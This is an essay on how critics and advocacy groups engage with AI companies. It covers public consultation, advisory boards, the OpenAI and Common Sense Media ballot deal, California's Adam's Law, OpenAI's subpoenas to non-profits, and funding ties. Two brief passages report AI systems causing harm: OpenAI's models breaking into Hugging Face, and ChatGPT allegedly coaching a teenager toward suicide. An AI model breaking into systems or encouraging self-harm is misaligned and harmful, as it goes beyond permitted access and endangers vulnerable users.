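For *Going public*, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They found that public participation gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies.

Interviewees described several obstacles. Participation took time and money, and its benefits were hard to measure. One interviewee was interested in doing more but gave higher priority to making language models truthful. It was often unclear who in a company was responsible for this work, and the people who did it got little recognition. Companies had no incentive to publish what they learned, which might be commercially valuable or embarrassing. General-purpose AI made participation harder, because members of the public find it easier to discuss a specific product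 than a system that might do almost anything.

One interviewee described problems more damning than these practical difficulties. After consulting participants on one project, the interviewee was told to "go back and get a different answer". The interviewee also said that companies could treat a conversation with a few black people as proof that a product was fair. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour was.

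By December 2023, when Groves published a longer version of *Going public*, leading companies were increasingly calling for public participation, and some had hired people specifically to run it. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* reports that companies now commonly name participation as an aspiration. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics* finds many developers "cautiously embracing public feedback" because they need it for their systems to work well. This practical motive is probably more durable than a sense of obligation, but it gives companies no reason to let the public decide anything.

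Anthropic's dialogues had overcome some of the old obstacles by 2026. A co-founder was clearly responsible for them, the company could afford to bring in scholars from around the world, and its researchers tested at least one idea that came out of a session. Yet the company mostly consulted experts instead of ordinary users, as Groves and colleagues had found elsewhere, and its guests still had no vote. Cost and unclear responsibility therefore can't fully explain why companies keep decisions to themselves. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* describes two pressures that a larger budget would not remove, the demand for profit and the belief that a company must release its technology quickly to compete.

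*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that people need ways to contest a company's decisions, because they disagree about what the public interest requires. With such a process, a Buddhist organisation that objected to how Claude comforts bereaved users could file a complaint and receive a reasoned reply, whether or not Anthropic had invited it to a dialogue.

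## When should a critic accept, refuse or leave?

Critics usually have to answer a company's invitation before they can know whether anyone there will listen. If they accept and the company ignores them, they have to decide how long to stay. People who joined, declined or resigned have publicly explained why, and there are good arguments for all three choices.

### The case for joining

The best reason to join is to learn things that outsiders can't. Axon's advisers, most of whom later resigned, debated its armed drone for more than a year before the public heard of it.

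Joining can also let a critic influence a text while it is still being drafted. Jim Steyer runs Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, and agreed in January 2026 to back a ballot measure jointly with OpenAI. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Steyer was interested in any strategy or combination of strategies that would get child-safety rules into law.

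Critics who join may understand the limits of what they are joining. The digital rights group Access Now joined the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings developers and campaigners together, around 2019. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, the group said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", but that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards.

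A critic inside a company can find allies among its staff. Employees who already share a worry may be taken more seriously if a respected critic raises it too. But critics who stay outside can also have such allies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who has criticized the company's policy work, says its employees still occasionally ask for her view of it.

### The case for refusing

A critic who joins lends the company credibility, often including on matters where the critic will have no say. In Accountable Tech's *Advocacy groups release open letter urging Facebook Oversight Board members*, ten campaign groups told members of the Facebook Oversight Board that Facebook had picked them for their commitment to human rights and free expression. The groups called the board "toothless", said it gave Facebook "a false air of legitimacy", and asked members to demand immediate changes or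 leave. "Toothless" was too strong, because the board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. The warning about legitimacy was fairer, because the board can decide little else.

Members may also start to censor themselves. Nathan Labenz waited a year to describe his removal from OpenAI's red team, partly because he worried about damaging the relationship. Outsiders also keep quiet for tactical reasons. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said nothing about a legal demand from OpenAI until California had enacted a bill he supported, because he didn't want to distract from it. But Calvin could choose when to speak and didn't need OpenAI's goodwill afterwards.

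One critic's acceptance can weaken the others, because a company that can settle with one group has less reason to talk to the rest. John Bennett directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which had lobbied alongside Common Sense Media. His first objection to the deal with OpenAI was that Steyer had negotiated it without the other child and consumer advocates, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

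Some refusals are simply about fit, as when Alessandro Acquisti left Google's council because he thought it the wrong forum for his work.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the state railway stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers most likely to fight for better service switched to trucks, and the railway could survive without them because it had public money.

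Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives them time to complain and try to persuade others. It works best when they could still leave, because managers can ignore a member who never will.

Hirschman also described how staying can go wrong. Some officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration doubted the Vietnam War but kept their jobs, and their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The doubters felt they had done their duty, their colleagues felt they had heard both sides, and everyone could discount objections they expected. Members of an AI company's advisory board could easily end up in the same role.

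Critics can't fully escape some organisations by leaving them. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools, and critics who leave an AI company's board are still affected by its products. This gives the critics a reason to stay longer than a dissatisfied customer would, and to keep criticising the company if they do leave.

### A bargaining condition

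A simple condition shows when a threat to leave should work. It is illustrative, and the units are invented. A company yields to a critic if

chance of a public exit × legitimacy it would lose > cost of yielding

Suppose the company would lose 10 units of legitimacy if the critic left, and the change the critic wants would cost it 4.

| Situation | Legitimacy lost on exit | Chance of exit | Expected loss | Does the company yield? |
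|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic reluctant to leave | 10 | 20% | 2 | No |
| Critic ready to leave | 10 | 60% | 6 | Yes |
| Ready to leave, but 7 units already secured | 3 | 60% | 1.8 | No |
| As above, but leaving causes a scandal costing 5 more | 8 | 60% | 4.8 | Yes |

In the third row, the company permanently gained 7 units when it announced the critic's appointment, because most of the audience saw the announcement and will never hear about the resignation. Only 3 units remain at stake, so the company would refuse even if it were certain the critic would leave. With a 60% chance of exit, the threat works only if the company has secured less than about 3.3 units. Critics should therefore ask for their most important concession before the company announces their appointment, while they can still withhold all 10 units.

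The condition also assumes that yielding will keep the critic from leaving. If there is a 30% chance that the critic will leave even if the company yields, yielding only reduces the chance of exit from 60% to 30%. That reduction is worth 3 units, which is less than the company loses by yielding. A critic who wants to use this kind of pressure should tell the company what would make them stay.

The basic condition leaves out the extra damage a scandal does, which the last row adds. A resignation can remind people of older complaints and leave the company worse off than if it had never invited the critic. That may be part of the reason the resignations at Axon worked. The condition also leaves out the company's ability to find a replacement, its fear that one concession will encourage more demands, and what the critic loses by leaving. Most importantly, it leaves out persuasion. A company may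 yield because the critic is right, even if the critic would never resign.

### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large companies formed the Partnership on AI in 2016. By 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups. Access Now resigned that October, after about a year as a member.

In its resignation letter, Access Now said that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the partnership. It had found no sign that the partnership had changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that the partnership's work could never match that position. Access Now wrote politely about what it had learned from other members.

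Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* that changing an industry takes time and that the partnership had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons said early results included a deepfake detection contest that Facebook and Microsoft had joined, and work on fairness and transparency that had influenced how some companies handled those problems. Lyons declined to name the companies that had taken part in that work. The partnership took no position on facial recognition because it chose topics case by case, based on where it could have the most effect.

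This reply is reasonable about timing but gives little evidence of influence, because entering a contest is a modest commitment and nobody can verify a change at an unnamed company.

The bargaining condition correctly predicts that Access Now's exit would not win a ban. If 50 non-profits together supplied 10 units of legitimacy, the certain departure of one would reduce the partnership's legitimacy by 0.2 units. A ban would have been expensive for Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition. But this is an easy test, since almost any theory would predict the same result. Access Now had also already decided to leave when it announced its exit in the letter, so the partnership had no chance to bargain.

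Pressure from outside had already achieved more. During the protests over racial justice in June 2020, Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had all led or supported campaigns for bans while remaining members of the partnership, so Access Now could have campaigned without leaving. Leaving may still have been right, because a group with few staff has better uses for their time than meetings that can't produce what it wants.

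### OpenAI's deal with Common Sense Media

Common Sense Media had more to bargain with than Access Now, because it could take its proposal directly to voters. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots that Common Sense had sponsored and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, Steyer blamed "tremendous pressure" from the industry. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure with similar provisions. In December, OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law, as CalMatters (2026) reports. Under both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win, so OpenAI might have defeated the stricter one without persuading anyone to vote against it.

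On 9 January 2026, the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country.

OpenAI gave up a measure that would have required it to do almost nothing new. It accepted age-estimation rules, independent safety audits, a ban on advertising aimed at children, and limits on emotional manipulation. Some of this required little extra work, because OpenAI was already developing software to estimate users' ages.

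Common Sense gave up a ban on smartphones in schools and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation. It also dropped families' right to sue and left enforcement to California's attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). The chatbot ban may have mattered a great deal to OpenAI. The company was then planning to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, so a broad version of the ban might have shut teenagers out of ChatGPT altogether.

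Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was unusually frank about what the company gained from its deal with Common Sense. He told KQED that the group had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust was essential to "the societal license to be able to operate", which is close to a definition of legitimacy. OpenAI may have had other motives too, since the deal also spared it an expensive fight at the ballot box.

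### Other groups object

Within weeks, CITED and another group, Tech Oversight California, wrote to lawmakers opposing the merged measure. The groups said it would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections, and that its definition of "severe harms" left out the mental and emotional distress a chatbot can cause. Bennett added that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers. LAist reports that Common Sense did not directly answer these objections, but said the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, whether voters or the legislature passed it.

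In March, a wider coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. In a letter signed and quoted by the privacy group EPIC (2026), the coalition wrote that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules" and noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

The dispute ended in the legislature. On 26 March, in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), Steyer endorsed a bill by three legislators, one of whom had written the bill Newsom vetoed. The new bill passed at the end of August, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. The legislators called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. The table compares the merged measure with the law's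 terms as described in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

| Subject | Merged ballot measure, January 2026 | Adam's Law, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Companies estimate users' ages | Companies must use a signal of the user's age bracket |
| Audits | Independent, with risks reported to the attorney general | Independent, with findings sent to the attorney general |
| Advertising | Ban on targeting children | Strict limits on targeting children in chats |
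| Manipulation | No simulated romance with children or encouraging them to withdraw from family | Liability for not taking reasonable measures against similar outputs, flattery and sexual content |
| Lawsuits by families | No; the attorney general enforces | Yes, for several kinds of violation |

Adam's Law restored the right to sue that Common Sense had bargained away and added default time limits that only a parent can change. The merged measure was apparently stricter on advertising.

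The groups that refused the deal therefore got much of what they wanted, but they can't claim all the credit, because the legislators had wanted similar rules before the deal existed and Raine's parents supported the bill publicly. Companies also got some of what they wanted. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that five developers joined the negotiations and that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it doesn't allow users under 18. Lawmakers also narrowed some of the liability provisions shortly before the vote.

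OpenAI told Newsom in a letter dated 28 August that it "strongly supports" the bill (OpenAI (2026)). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a Politico report that Altman tried to speak to Newsom, apparently in the same week, to influence the legislation. OpenAI may have supported the bill and still wanted to soften it.

The deal may have helped the bill a little. After OpenAI publicly accepted audits and age checks in January, it would have been hard for the company to call them unworkable in August. But by then OpenAI had also moved from opposing state AI laws in general to helping shape them, which could explain its support just as well. Common Sense's best decision was to stay free to back something stronger. If it had promised to support only the merged measure, it would have had to oppose its own allies or break its word.

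### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Critics who stay outside a company avoid lending it their names, but they can face legal pressure. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven non-profits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas (legal demands for documents) in 2025. The subpoenas came out of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop its restructuring.

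Encode, which had three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. It was also campaigning for SB 53, a California bill that required large AI companies to be more open about safety and protected whistleblowers. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that in early August, OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's at dinner time.

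On 19 August, another process server came to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies (Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston said that complying with OpenAI's subpoena would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. He wrote that he would happily have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him.

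OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said that it was surprising for a safety group to side with Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with a competitor. He added that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers and that this one had phoned ahead. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

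Kwon published the full list of nine requests, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, a very hostile commentary. Several requests fit Kwon's explanation, such as those about Musk's role in founding Encode. But one was for all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", and another was for everything about OpenAI's own governance, whether or not Musk was involved. Kwon answered that lawyers normally start with the word "all" and narrow the request in negotiation. That is plausible, but a broad opening demand is still a heavy burden for an organisation of three people. OpenAI asked for much more than its explanation required, though this doesn't prove that it meant to intimidate anyone.

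The subpoenas did not silence these two critics. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, Newsom signed SB 53, and Calvin then gave a full account of what had happened, though he called that period the most stressful of his career. Other small groups may have decided, without anyone knowing, not to criticize OpenAI.

A year later, after its own models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The break-in is much more likely to have caused that request than anything Encode said. But Encode and its allies had helped put in place the law that OpenAI wanted strengthened, and they had done so without a seat at OpenAI.

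### How radical critics help moderate ones

Critics who refuse to deal with a company can improve the terms for those who accept. Researchers call this the radical flank effect, and David Baron, Margaret Neale and Hayagreeva Rao (2016) apply it to companies in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*. When radical campaigners threaten a company with demands it won't meet, it has more reason to deal with moderate ones, whose cooperation can protect it.

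For example, suppose a moderate group's endorsement is worth 3 units to a developer, and the group wants a change that would make the developer 4 units worse off. The developer says no. Then a radical group starts a campaign that would do 6 units of damage to the developer, and the moderates' endorsement would halve that damage. The endorsement is now worth 6 units, the original 3 plus the 3 units of damage it would prevent, so the developer agrees to the change.

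The moderates got their deal because of pressure from people who may despise them for making it. They may also have settled for less than that pressure could have won, since the developer would have agreed to up to 6 units and they asked for only 4. Bennett's complaint about Common Sense was partly that it had settled for too little. If Steyer had shown CITED the terms before agreeing, Common Sense would have known more about what its allies thought it could get.

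The events in California only partly fit the theory. Common Sense had created the main threat itself by proposing a strict ballot measure, and the more radical coalition against the deal formed afterwards. Legislators then decided the outcome. Radicals can also make things harder for moderates, because a company may treat all its critics as one hostile group. OpenAI did something like this when it issued subpoenas suggesting that separate non-profits might be working with Musk.

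### Grants and jobs

Money from a developer makes a critic less likely to leave or object, even if nobody orders the critic to stay or keep quiet. In the bargaining example, a grant that paid half a group's salaries might cut the group's chance of leaving from 60% to 20%, and the company would no longer need to yield.

In 2017, the New America think tank parted with Barry Lynn's team, which studied monopolies, after Lynn praised a large European fine against Google. The New York Times reported that Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million over the years, and that Schmidt had complained about Lynn's statement. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied that the content of the team's work was the reason and blamed Lynn's failure to cooperate with colleagues. Google denied any part in the decision. Both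 denials could be true, but other researchers there would still have learned to be careful about Google.

Funding can also restrict what a recipient discloses. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems that the research group Epoch AI created to test AI models. Epoch revealed this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced an impressive score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. This was a good answer, but it came too late for those who might have refused to take part.

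Companies also hire their critics. In early 2019, Facebook hired three privacy advocates: Nate Cardozo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Robyn Greene of New America's technology institute, and Nathan White of Access Now. Cardozo had once written that Facebook's business depended on "our collective confusion and apathy about privacy". He said that he had been sceptical too, but that the privacy team knew his views and wanted him anyway. An employee like Cardozo may well have more influence over a product than an adviser who visits four times a year. But the public loses an independent critic, and other advocates learn that criticism can lead to a well-paid job at the company they criticize.

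A group that refuses developers' money still depends on other donors, who have their own interests. Kwon was right that the public has reason to want to know who pays OpenAI's critics. The same applies to groups that OpenAI pays, so a critic who accepts a grant should insist on being free to disclose it from the first day.
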